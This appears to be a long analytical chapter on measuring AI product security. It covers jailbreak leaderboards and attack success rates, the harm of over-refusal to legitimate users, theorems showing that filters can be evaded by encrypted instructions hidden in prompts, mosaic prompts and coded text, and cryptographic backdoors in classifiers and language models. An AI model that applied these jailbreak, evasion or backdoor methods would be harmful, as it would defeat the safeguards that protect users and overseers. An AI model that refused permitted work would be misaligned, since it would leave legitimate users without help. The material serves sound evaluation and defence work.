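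*Gandalf the Red* (2025) builds this trade-off into a threat model called D-SEC. It treats attackers and legitimate users as separate groups, follows each of them over several messages, and combines security and usefulness in one quantity that a developer can try to maximise. In a very simple version, the quantity would be

> usefulness to legitimate users − *w* × success rate of attackers

where *w* expresses how much usefulness the developer would give up to stop attacks. A bank's assistant that can move money needs a large *w*, while one that suggests recipes can manage with a small one.

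*Gandalf the Red* collected 279,000 attacks through Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick AI systems, and compared them with data from ordinary users. It found that defences built into a model, such as extra instructions, can make the product less useful even when they don't block any requests, so counting refusals would not measure that loss. It recommends restricting a product to a narrow range of tasks, combining several defences, and using defences that respond to a user's earlier behaviour.

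Considering a user's earlier messages helps distinguish attackers from ordinary users. Suppose a filter flags 60% of attack messages and 1% of harmless ones. If the product blocks every flagged message, about 18% of ordinary users will have at least one message blocked in 20. If it instead suspends an account after three flags, only about one ordinary user in a thousand loses access within 20 messages, while an attacker is suspended after five messages on average. Attack messages still reach the model until the suspension, so this works best when a single attempt rarely succeeds. It also assumes that attackers can't easily open new accounts.

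The balance between the two kinds of error also depends on how common attacks are. Anthropic reports that, without any product instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects. With the instructions used on the claude.ai website, the first figure rose to 99.53%, but the model also refused 0.34% of the harmless requests. If one in a hundred requests on sensitive subjects is harmful, the instructions cause about seven wrongful refusals for each harmful answer they prevent. That is worthwhile if the harmful answer could help someone hurt another person, but not if it would only embarrass the vendor.

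A single score can hide a trade-off between refusing malicious requests and completing legitimate ones. Anthropic reports that, in a test of requests to the coding agent Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused more malicious requests than Opus 5 (92.37% compared with 89.00%) but completed fewer legitimate ones (91.55% compared with 99.82%). The later Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison, and refused malicious requests least often.

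Safeguards can make a tool less useful without causing it to refuse. When the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 trigger, an older and less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes affects harmless requests. The rate varies widely between kinds of work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, and that the fallback rate on one programming benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100%. To measure this loss, testers would have to compare the quality of the work with the safeguards on and off, separately for each kind of task.

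## How well do current AI products withstand testing?

Developers choose their own attacks, judges and attempt limits, so their published figures are rarely comparable between companies. Tests are more informative when one outside team attacks several products in the same way. In June and July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI ran such a test on flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok.

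### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) turned 67 known jailbreak techniques into building blocks that a program can recombine. Most came from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three of the techniques carry the harmful request itself, for example by embedding it in a fictional document. The others change the setting, disguise the text or follow up on the model's first answer. More than 100 million combinations are possible, so the team tested 1,000 that a program drew at random and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together.

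The team used 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whoever asked, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim. The team counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it drew usable help on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and moved to larger sets only if it worked on half of them.

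| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |

The expert red-teamer did much better than random search on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the red-teamer's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones, even though the red-teamer had not tailored them to any model. Both searches succeeded most in the same domains, so the red-teamer seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

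The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. An answer counted as a success only if three automated judges all rated it compliant, relevant and sufficiently detailed. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the judges wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. At those rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and would not count as universal.

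Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, but this is weaker evidence of good defenses than it looks, because the judges missed a third of the successes in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, even a jailbreak that always worked would not have counted as universal. Better evidence is that Grok's filters rejected at least 80% of plain biology requests before the model answered, and Gemini's rejected at least 97%.

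The test covered only text conversations with models through their developers' programming interfaces. The models had no tools or outside documents, so the results don't measure vulnerability to prompt injection. The team also left out adaptive attacks, which are often the most effective against well-defended models, because it considered them too expensive to run at this scale.

### How finding nothing became a price

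The $58 for Grok 4.5 is what the team spent on random search against the model, divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks the search found. The average for cyber requests alone was $24. A jailbreak had to be universal in only one domain to count, and neither search found one for Grok 4.5 in biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, nevertheless presents $58 as the price of an attack that worked in every domain.

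An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first. Their imagined attacker takes combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests, and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker then tests the survivors on about 103 requests, enough to distinguish fairly reliably between a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time. Apart from a correction for near-duplicates, the expected cost is

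> price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried before success

This gives $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain and leaving out biology.

If no combination succeeds, the last quantity cannot be estimated and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues instead use the lowest cost consistent with the data, which they calculate with the 3/*n* rule for a run of *n* failures. After 1,000 failures, the rule implies that at most about 0.3% of such combinations are universal, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. The published minimum of $14,200 is therefore about $43 per combination.

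This limit is on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If 0.3% of combinations were universal, one attacker in ten would find one within 35 tries, for about $1,500. The limit also applies only to random combinations of these 67 techniques, and an attacker with a new idea might succeed for less.

Timm and colleagues give the same minimum cost, $14,200, for an attacker who drops failed combinations after eight requests and for one who tests every combination on all 103. By their formula, these costs should differ about thirteenfold when almost nothing passes the first check. If $14,200 is right for the full test, the minimum for the attacker who drops failures early is only about $1,100. They also give the same minimum for all the models, although the price of a request depends on the provider.

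FAR.AI's claim that costs varied more than a hundredfold is therefore shaky. It compares the average of $58 with a minimum that the team calculated differently. An attacker who runs the full test every time would spend $719 to $954 on Grok 4.5 outside biology, which reduces the gap to a factor of 15 to 20. The ranking is much more dependable because it stayed the same under every set of assumptions the team tried, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference between 63 successes in 1,000 and none.

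### The Minimal Standard and Google DeepMind's reply

FAR.AI used the same techniques to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of these techniques can reliably get usable help from it with cyberattacks or weapons capable of mass casualties. A model that fails lacks protection that competitors already provide. The standard leaves out adaptive attacks and other kinds of harm, so a model that meets it may still be insecure.

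Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence: monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, filtering inputs and outputs separately, and training the model to put its developer's instructions above the user's. They argue that the weaknesses are fixable because other companies already use these methods. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show that a product can withstand these attacks, but the test contained no harmless requests, so it doesn't show how much legitimate work the defences block. Fable 5's filters rejected all 360 harmful requests when the team sent them without any jailbreak. The filters may detect harmful requests accurately, or they may also block many legitimate chemistry requests.

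Rohin Shah, who directs work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that some jailbreaks are less serious than others, so nobody should treat the results as a full assessment of Gemini. He has a point, because the judges did not check whether the answers were accurate, and outside experts disagreed somewhat about how harmful the chemistry and explosives requests were. A count of universal jailbreaks also can't measure how much they would help a criminal. But every company's model faced the same requests, so differences in severity don't explain why Gemini answered requests that Claude and GPT refused.

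### Three Claude models and two kinds of attack

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (June 2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested how often automated attackers could get Claude models to fulfil individual harmful requests. The study covers 7,826 requests, ranging from hate speech and fraud to malware and child exploitation. A revised version added a newer model.

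Three models faced two of the attacks in full. In *tree search*, an attacking model writes several versions of a request, keeps the most promising, and revises them for up to three rounds. In *one-shot persuasion*, it rewrites the request once, using appeals to authority, role-play and similar methods, without seeing any response. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed that it had worked. The figures below are percentages.

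| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, both attacks together | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| Success, tree search | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| Success, persuasion | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Attempts that drew any answer | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13 | 9.74 | 12.07 |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07 | 0.69 | 9.50 |

When the models answered, tree search succeeded about equally often against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5 looks much harder to break when all attempts are counted, but it returned nothing in 44% of them, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8.

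A product can lower its attack success rate by refusing more often without becoming more robust. If it rejected half of all suspicious-looking requests at random, its attack success rate would halve, but attackers could get past the extra refusals by asking again, and half the nurses who asked about drug overdoses would get no answer. A robust product refuses harmful requests even when an attacker disguises them, so it doesn't have to turn the nurses away to stop attackers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on refusing harmful requests, including under common jailbreak techniques, and on answering legitimate ones.

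Comparing the adjusted rates also requires care, because Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 answered different sets of requests, and those that got past Fable 5's refusals may have been unusually well disguised. The unadjusted rates are a better measure of how often an attacker obtained harmful help, since an empty reply gives the attacker nothing.

Differences in refusal rates explain little of the result for persuasion, because even among answered attempts, Fable 5.1 gave harmful help nearly 14 times as often as Fable 5. Franco concludes that the newer model became easier to persuade. But he also replaced the attacking model between the two rounds of testing, so a better attacker might explain part of the difference. He argues that a better attacker would have improved persuasion and tree search about equally. That is doubtful, because one-shot persuasion depends entirely on the quality of a single text,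 while tree search can recover from a poor start. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done this.

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many of the five judges must confirm an answer. If two votes were enough, Opus 4.8 would be slightly easier to break than Fable 5.1 (9.91% compared with 9.75%). One judge confirmed only 20% of the answers it reviewed, while the others confirmed 58% to 67%, so reaching the required four votes often meant all the others had to agree. Attacks on Fable 5 had the lowest success rate under every rule.

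Franco's results are a good reason not to apply one version's test results to the next. Tree search on requests about child safety succeeded about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5 (5.5% compared with 10.2%), a difference that a stronger attacker cannot explain. On requests about psychological manipulation, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 45.6% of attempts, its worst result in any subcategory. Fable 5 was the weakest of the three on misinformation. A company that upgraded from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 based on Fable 5's results would have misjudged the new version's strengths and weaknesses.

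Franco's 426 successful attacks on Fable 5 are compatible with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks, because Franco's attackers could write a new text for every request, while FAR.AI looked for one method that would work on most requests in a dangerous domain. Much of Franco's list also concerns less severe harms, and his two attacks succeeded against Fable 5 on only 0.28% of cybersecurity attempts. The two studies had similar results for fixed disguises such as codes and ciphers, which worked 80 times against Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Fable 5 in about 47,000 attempts on each model.

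### Developers' figures and tests of newer models

FAR.AI and Franco tested models that their developers have since replaced. Some of the figures for newer models come from the developers themselves. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, says that the model resists jailbreaks and prompt injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that, on its own collection of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%, which means that Astra's rate of failing to refuse was about a fifth of Sol's.

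The 59% seems hard to reconcile with Sol's perfect result in FAR.AI's test. OpenAI was probably measuring how well the models refuse by themselves, since it presents the figure as evidence of better model training, while FAR.AI attacked Sol with OpenAI's filters in place. OpenAI's collection may also contain stronger attacks.

A test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows more directly how much can depend on the filters. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes an outside assessment of biological risks in the weeks before the model's release on November 17. SecureBio asked several versions for help with evading screening. Every version refused throughout the assessment when the full production safeguards were on, but an early version rarely refused when the separate biological classifiers were switched off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version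 that refused every request even without the classifiers. Testing only with the full safeguards on would have missed the early version's weakness, which would have mattered as soon as someone got past the classifiers.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports prompt injection figures that OpenAI published in October. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones, so indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern for the previous generation. An email assistant mainly faces indirect attacks, so the lower figure is the relevant one for its users.

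Anthropic's prompt injection results can help someone choose between Opus 5.5 and Opus 5, and OpenAI's jailbreak figures of 91.5% and 59% allow a similar comparison of Astra and Sol. But readers can't tell from these figures whether Opus 5.5 resists injection better than GPT-6 Sol, because the companies used different attacks and tasks.

Gray Swan, which also supplies attack tests to Anthropic, compares newer models from different companies in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt obtains help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

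| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

By this measure, Gemini 4 Neon was about four times as easy to break as GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons and twice as easy on biological weapons. These figures can't be compared with FAR.AI's results for older models. A model with a 1.4% chance of being broken per attempt could still have no universal jailbreak, since different attacks may work on different requests.

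The security firm PromptArmor claims that its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark of prompt injection in office work to have produced successful attacks on another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark uses long tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in showing that models are vulnerable. But if the claim is true, a buyer who saw only the other benchmarks would have thought that Carbon resisted every attack.

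### Are products becoming harder to break?

The best-defended products now take much more effort to break than they did two years ago. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for certain kinds of malicious request, the better-protected model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. One pair of models is not enough to establish a rate of improvement, and the institute's experts still found vulnerabilities in every system they tested. The institute later used automated attacks to defeat leading classifiers as well.

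FAR.AI's tests of earlier models also show uneven progress. Its attacks produced no universal jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two models that did best. Timm and colleagues attribute this to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. The expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3 and none for the newer Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 was about as weak as Grok 4.3 or weaker.

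AI products still differ widely in how well they resist attack. In November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models in a public contest run by Gray Swan. They succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the hardest model to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, and in 11.4% against the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 of them ever succeeded. *Security Stress Test*, a separate FAR.AI study, found an even weaker product, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An attack that claimed special authorisation took about 45 minutes to develop and succeeded against it 99.6% of the time.

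An attacker who can choose between products will do best with the least protected one that is capable enough for the job, so a company that strengthens its own model protects society less if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But in prompt injection, the attacker has to break whichever assistant the victim uses, so someone who chooses a well-defended email assistant benefits from its defenses whatever other companies do.

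## What limits on defences can be proved?

After an attack defeats a defence, a better version of it might be secure. An impossibility theorem is more conclusive because it proves that no defence of a stated kind can provide a stated guarantee.

Theorems about the limits of defences are easy to misread because readers can miss whether they concern *some* models or *every* model. A vendor might claim that its filter for harmful prompts can protect any model a customer chooses. A proof that some models defeat every fast filter would refute that claim, but not the narrower claim that the filter protects the particular model inside an email assistant. The best-known theorem about AI filters concerns only some models, although Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presented it as covering every filter-based system, including future ones.

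### Indistinguishability and time-lock puzzles

The theorem uses two ideas from cryptography. For the first, suppose a coin toss decides which of two sources a text comes from, and a program that is given the text has to name the source. A blind guess is right half the time. The sources are *computationally indistinguishable* if no program within a stated limit on computing does noticeably better than a blind guess. The limit matters because a program with unlimited time could, for example, tell an encrypted message from random characters by trying every key.

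The other idea is the *time-lock puzzle*, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. It lets a sender lock a message quickly, while anyone else needs a chosen amount of computing to open it. In the original version, the sender picks two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n* and a random number *r*. To find the key, a solver squares *r* over and over, *t* times in all, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*:

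> *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. The sender knows *p* and *q*, and can therefore replace the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). If *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The sender divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16. With realistic primes and a *t* of one billion, the solver needs a billion squarings and the sender a few thousand multiplications.

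Cryptographers believe that solvers have no shortcut of their own because decades of attempts to find one have failed, but nobody has proved it. Even this proof therefore depends partly on evidence from failed attacks.

### A harmful instruction inside an innocent prompt

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider a company that puts a filter in front of a powerful model it does not trust. The filter's builders can send the model as many test prompts as they like, but the filter does not use the model's weights. The filter also runs much faster than the model. If the filter were as capable as the model, the company could use it instead, but would then have to make the filter itself safe.

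Innocent prompts come from *G*, a language model that imitates ordinary users. These prompts have to vary a lot, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.

Ball and colleagues prove that for every model *M* and every such *G*, someone can build an attacker's prompt generator *G′* and an altered model *M′* with three properties:

- For any instruction on a list of harmful ones, *G′* writes a prompt to which *M′* responds almost exactly as *M* would respond to the bare instruction.
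- *M′* almost always answers innocent prompts just as *M* does.
- No sufficiently fast filter can reliably distinguish the prompts of *G′* from those of *G*.

The proof gives a recipe for building both:

1. The attacker makes a time-lock puzzle and encrypts the harmful instruction, using the puzzle's solution as the key.
2. The attacker converts the puzzle and the encrypted instruction into a string of bits that looks random.
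3. The attacker uses these bits to write a prompt with *G*. A language model chooses each word partly at random, so if "beach" and "mountain" are equally likely, a 0 might select "beach" and a 1 "mountain". The result might be an ordinary request for holiday advice.
4. *M′* contains a copy of *G* and works backwards from the words to the bits.
5. *M′* solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. If the decrypted text is not on the list of harmful instructions, *M′* answers the prompt normally.

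If the assumption about time-lock puzzles holds, no fast filter can pick out the attacker's prompts. Those prompts differ from innocent ones only in the bits used to generate them, so a filter that picked them out could also distinguish a locked puzzle from random bits without having time to solve it, which contradicts the assumption.

Step 4 needed a new technique because a word alone may not reveal which bits the attacker used to choose it. If a word has a probability of 3/4, for example, three of the four possible pairs of bits lead to it. Ball and colleagues therefore carry the leftover randomness into the choice of the next word, so that the complete prompt determines all the bits.

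In the proof, the puzzle is in the wording of the prompt, so removing the setting that lets users of some products choose the random seed would not stop the attack. Quanta Magazine describes the puzzle as being in that seed, which might suggest otherwise.

The attacker doesn't need time-lock puzzles if it shares a secret key with *M′*, or if *M′* has a public key. Ball and colleagues show that in these cases a filter fails even if it has much more computing power than the model, for the same reason that a fast computer cannot read well-encrypted messages.

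### What the theorem means for real products

The theorem's main limitation is that someone has to build *M′*. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) warn that the theorem does not show that an arbitrary deployed model can be jailbroken. An honestly trained model has no routine for turning holiday requests back into bits, so an attacker would have to explain the decoding in the prompt, where a filter might detect the explanation.

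Ball and colleagues give two reasons to take the theorem seriously anyway. One is an analogy with cryptography, where weaknesses that looked artificial have later caused real losses. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. But one case doesn't show how often theoretical weaknesses become practical, since nobody keeps a list of those that never did. The Ethereum flaw was also in a program that already existed. The analogy is still a good reason to look for practical versions of the attack, and researchers soon found one that worked on Grok and other products. It used a simple cipher and open instructions for decoding it.

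Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) give the other reason in the conference version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. An outside body that imposes a filter without inspecting the model needs one that works for every model, so a single counterexample defeats it. This argument holds for a regulator, or for a company that buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust. It matters much less to a vendor that trained its own model and has good reason to think that nobody built in a secret decoder.

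The theorem also requires a large gap in speed between the filter and the model. If the model can take *t* steps, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than *t*^ε, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. If ε were 1/2 and the model could take a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters that take far fewer than a million. It doesn't cover a filter with a hundredth of the model's computing. Ball and colleagues conclude that resources for safety must "match or exceed" those for capability. That may be wise policy, but the proof doesn't establish it, nor does it show that an equally powerful filter would succeed.

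The theorem does not apply to products whose prompts are too short or too uniform to hide a puzzle. With a 2,048-bit *n*, a common size, the hidden data would take thousands of bits. English text has roughly one bit of unpredictability per letter, so the prompt would have to be at least a page or two long. An assistant that reads long emails accepts enough text to hide a puzzle, unlike one that offers a menu of fixed requests.

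A filter could also paraphrase each prompt, which would scramble the bits. Ball and colleagues also have a theorem about such filters, but it requires the attacker and the model to share a secret key. It covers only edits that some watermark, a hidden statistical mark in generated text, can survive. No known watermark survives every paraphrase, so the theorem does not rule out thorough paraphrasing as a defence.

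### Harm that an output filter cannot recognise

*M′* gives its harmful answer in plain language, so a second filter that reads the answer might catch what the first one missed. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about output filters. It holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model.

Ball and colleagues define harm for this theorem using a *harmfulness oracle*, a function that assigns each text a number, with zero for harmless texts and higher numbers for more harmful ones. The oracle represents what would eventually happen if people acted on the text, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it. Their example of harm that is hard to see in advance is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client.

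They show that every model and every oracle can be altered so that no efficient filter can distinguish the altered model's harmful outputs from the original model's ordinary ones. The altered model hides a locked message in innocent-looking text, as the attacker did before. The altered oracle unlocks the message and rates the text by the message's content. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the result and makes the change of oracle explicit.

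The theorem doesn't directly apply to a company that has already decided what counts as harmful, because the proof changes that definition. The change is small in one respect, since the two oracles agree on almost everything the original model writes. But a locked message can hurt someone only if a person or machine eventually opens it. In the main version of the proof, no realistic computer could run long enough to do so. With a weaker lock, a criminal might open it in a week, but a filter given a week could open it too. In practice, as Ball and colleagues also conclude, an output filter can fail if it has less computing power than the people who will use the output. The theorem does not show that filters must miss the discriminatory business plan, which contains no puzzle.

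Output filters can work well when the definition of harm is narrow and easy to check. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a filter that searched each response for a fixed set of secret values. None leaked in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the study eventually failed. However, a search for exact values would not catch a password that the model had spelled backwards.

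### Codes and harmless parts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had already argued that filters which judge the meaning of a text face unavoidable limits. One of their arguments uses Rice's theorem, which states that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property. A filter therefore cannot always determine whether code written by a model is malware.

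Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. A filter can also get round the theorem by rejecting any program it cannot verify. It will then block some harmless code, but it need not pass any malware. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no robust guardrails exist, and the same reply seems to apply to that argument. Rejecting whatever cannot be verified is much less useful against the hidden instructions that Ball and colleagues describe, because a filter that rejected every suspect prompt would have to reject the innocent ones too.

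Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a filter must allow everything or nothing if it has to forbid every coded version of a forbidden text without information about which codes the user knows. Suppose a filter permits a cake recipe and forbids a bomb recipe. A user and a model could use a code in which the cake recipe stands for the bomb recipe, so the filter would have to forbid the cake recipe as well. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text.

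The logic is sound, but the requirement is extreme, because a text counts as forbidden whenever some code *could* give it a forbidden meaning. The user also has to tell the model which code to use. Glukhov and colleagues accept that this proof does not cover a filter that examines the prompt and answer together.

Their third argument needs no code. In what they call a *mosaic prompt*, a user asks for harmless parts in separate conversations and assembles them afterwards. For example, ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, consists largely of functions that also appear in ordinary software. There is no good reason for a filter that checks each conversation separately to block requests for these functions.

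Even if a filter permits only two answers, such as "yes" and "no", a user could obtain a forbidden text one bit per conversation, provided the model followed the instructions and no filter blocked the questions. At eight bits per letter, a text of 1,000 letters would take 8,000 conversations. The number of conversations an attacker can hold is therefore important, and a vendor could notice such a pattern or limit the number per account.

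Mosaic prompts also require the attacker to know how the parts fit together. A model that lists the letters of the alphabet has, in a sense, supplied every possible text, but only someone who already knows a text can arrange the letters to produce it. The method is most useful to people who understand the overall design but lack the skill or time to make the pieces.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

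The results so far concern filters, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines a limit on testing itself. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a program that approves loans. The company installs a *backdoor*, a hidden way to control the program's decisions, and tells paying customers which small details of an application to change to guarantee approval.

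The backdoor can use a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered program checks the small details of each application for a valid signature. If it finds one, it gives whatever decision the key holder wants, and otherwise it behaves like the original program. Finding an input on which the two programs differ would require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

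This construction works for any classifier, and no efficient black-box test can detect the backdoor. If the bank ran a million random applications and found no errors, it could correctly use the 3/*n* rule to put the error rate on such applications below about three in a million, but the key holder would still succeed every time. A prompt filter is usually a classifier too, so a company that buys one from an untrusted supplier can't rule out a backdoor by sending it test emails.

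An auditor with white-box access might notice the signature check. But Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that an auditor cannot detect even with all the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. No efficient test can therefore certify such a classifier as robust, because a perfectly robust classifier could be indistinguishable from one that the trainer can fool on every input.

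The white-box constructions apply to far fewer models than the black-box one. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that they cover only networks with a single layer of random weights and that the original paper did not test them on any real architecture. A later method covers language models, but it relies on a form of code scrambling that is far too slow to use.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the white-box result to a class of deep networks. The backdoor lets the trainer take any input and find a very different one that the network treats as nearly the same. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the altered networks from honestly trained ones. The result requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix and that the remaining layers not stretch or shrink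 differences too much. Ordinary language models do not meet these conditions. The paper also reports that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key could fool the network more effectively than the key holder.

The limits on defences depend on who plants the backdoor. An outsider may be able to add false examples to the training data but control nothing else. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor installed only through the labels of such examples cannot have the secrecy of a digital signature. The training procedure learned the trigger rule from labelled examples, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the defender could reconstruct the trigger rules that the attacker could install. When the rule was cryptographically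 hard, the attacker could not install it and the defender could not reconstruct it. The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part.

### What a tester can still establish

A tester of the email assistant should not certify that a fast filter would stop every harmful prompt regardless of the model it protects, or that a clean black-box test rules out a backdoor. No amount of testing would justify either claim. Under the theorems, a tester can still measure how often stated attackers succeed against a particular version within a stated budget, which is also closer to what most buyers need.

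When the model or filter comes from someone else, the tester should ask how the supplier trained it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer could supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the trainer used them, although producing such proofs takes much more computing than the training. They also analyse adding random noise to each input, which can disable a backdoor the defender hasn't found. This works only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes an input, and a trainer who expects the noise can design a backdoor that withstands it.

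Access to a model's internals gives a tester more evidence. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) criticises external guard models for ignoring signals inside the main model. In the proof by Ball and colleagues, *M′* has to decrypt the harmful instruction before following it, so a monitor inside the model might find the decrypted instruction. Nobody has proved that such monitors always work, and the white-box backdoors show that complete access to the weights is not always enough to detect a backdoor.

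Some guarantees do not depend on recognising harmful text. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access control, which limits what a system can do after it has handled material from an untrusted source. For example, if a fixed program prevents an assistant from sending mail to unapproved addresses, a hidden instruction cannot change that rule, even if every filter misses the instruction.

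## Which security guarantees can be proved for an AI system?

Researchers can prove useful security guarantees for an AI system if they state precisely what an attacker may do and what must not happen as a result. They first did this for image classifiers, by assuming a limit on how much the attacker could change a picture. For assistants that read and act on text, they have had more success by limiting what the assistant can do.

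### Certified robustness for image classifiers

A *certificate* is a proof that no change within a stated distance alters the classifier's answer for a particular image. The best-known method for large networks is *randomised smoothing*, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee in 2019. The method is now mostly of historical interest, but it is an example of a complete guarantee.

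The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise in each brightness value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. Suppose the classifier answers "cat" with probability *p* on a noisy copy, and *p* is more than half. The most common answer then stays "cat" for every image whose distance from the original is less than

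> *R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, *σ* is 0.5 and *p* is 90%, then Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 1.28 and *R* is 0.64.

The proof works because moving the image a distance *d* only moves the centre of the noise, so the old and new clouds of noisy copies overlap and the classifier cannot behave completely differently on them. In the worst case the probability of "cat" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*), which stays above one half until *d* reaches *R*. The proof does not depend on how the classifier works, so it holds for a network of any size.

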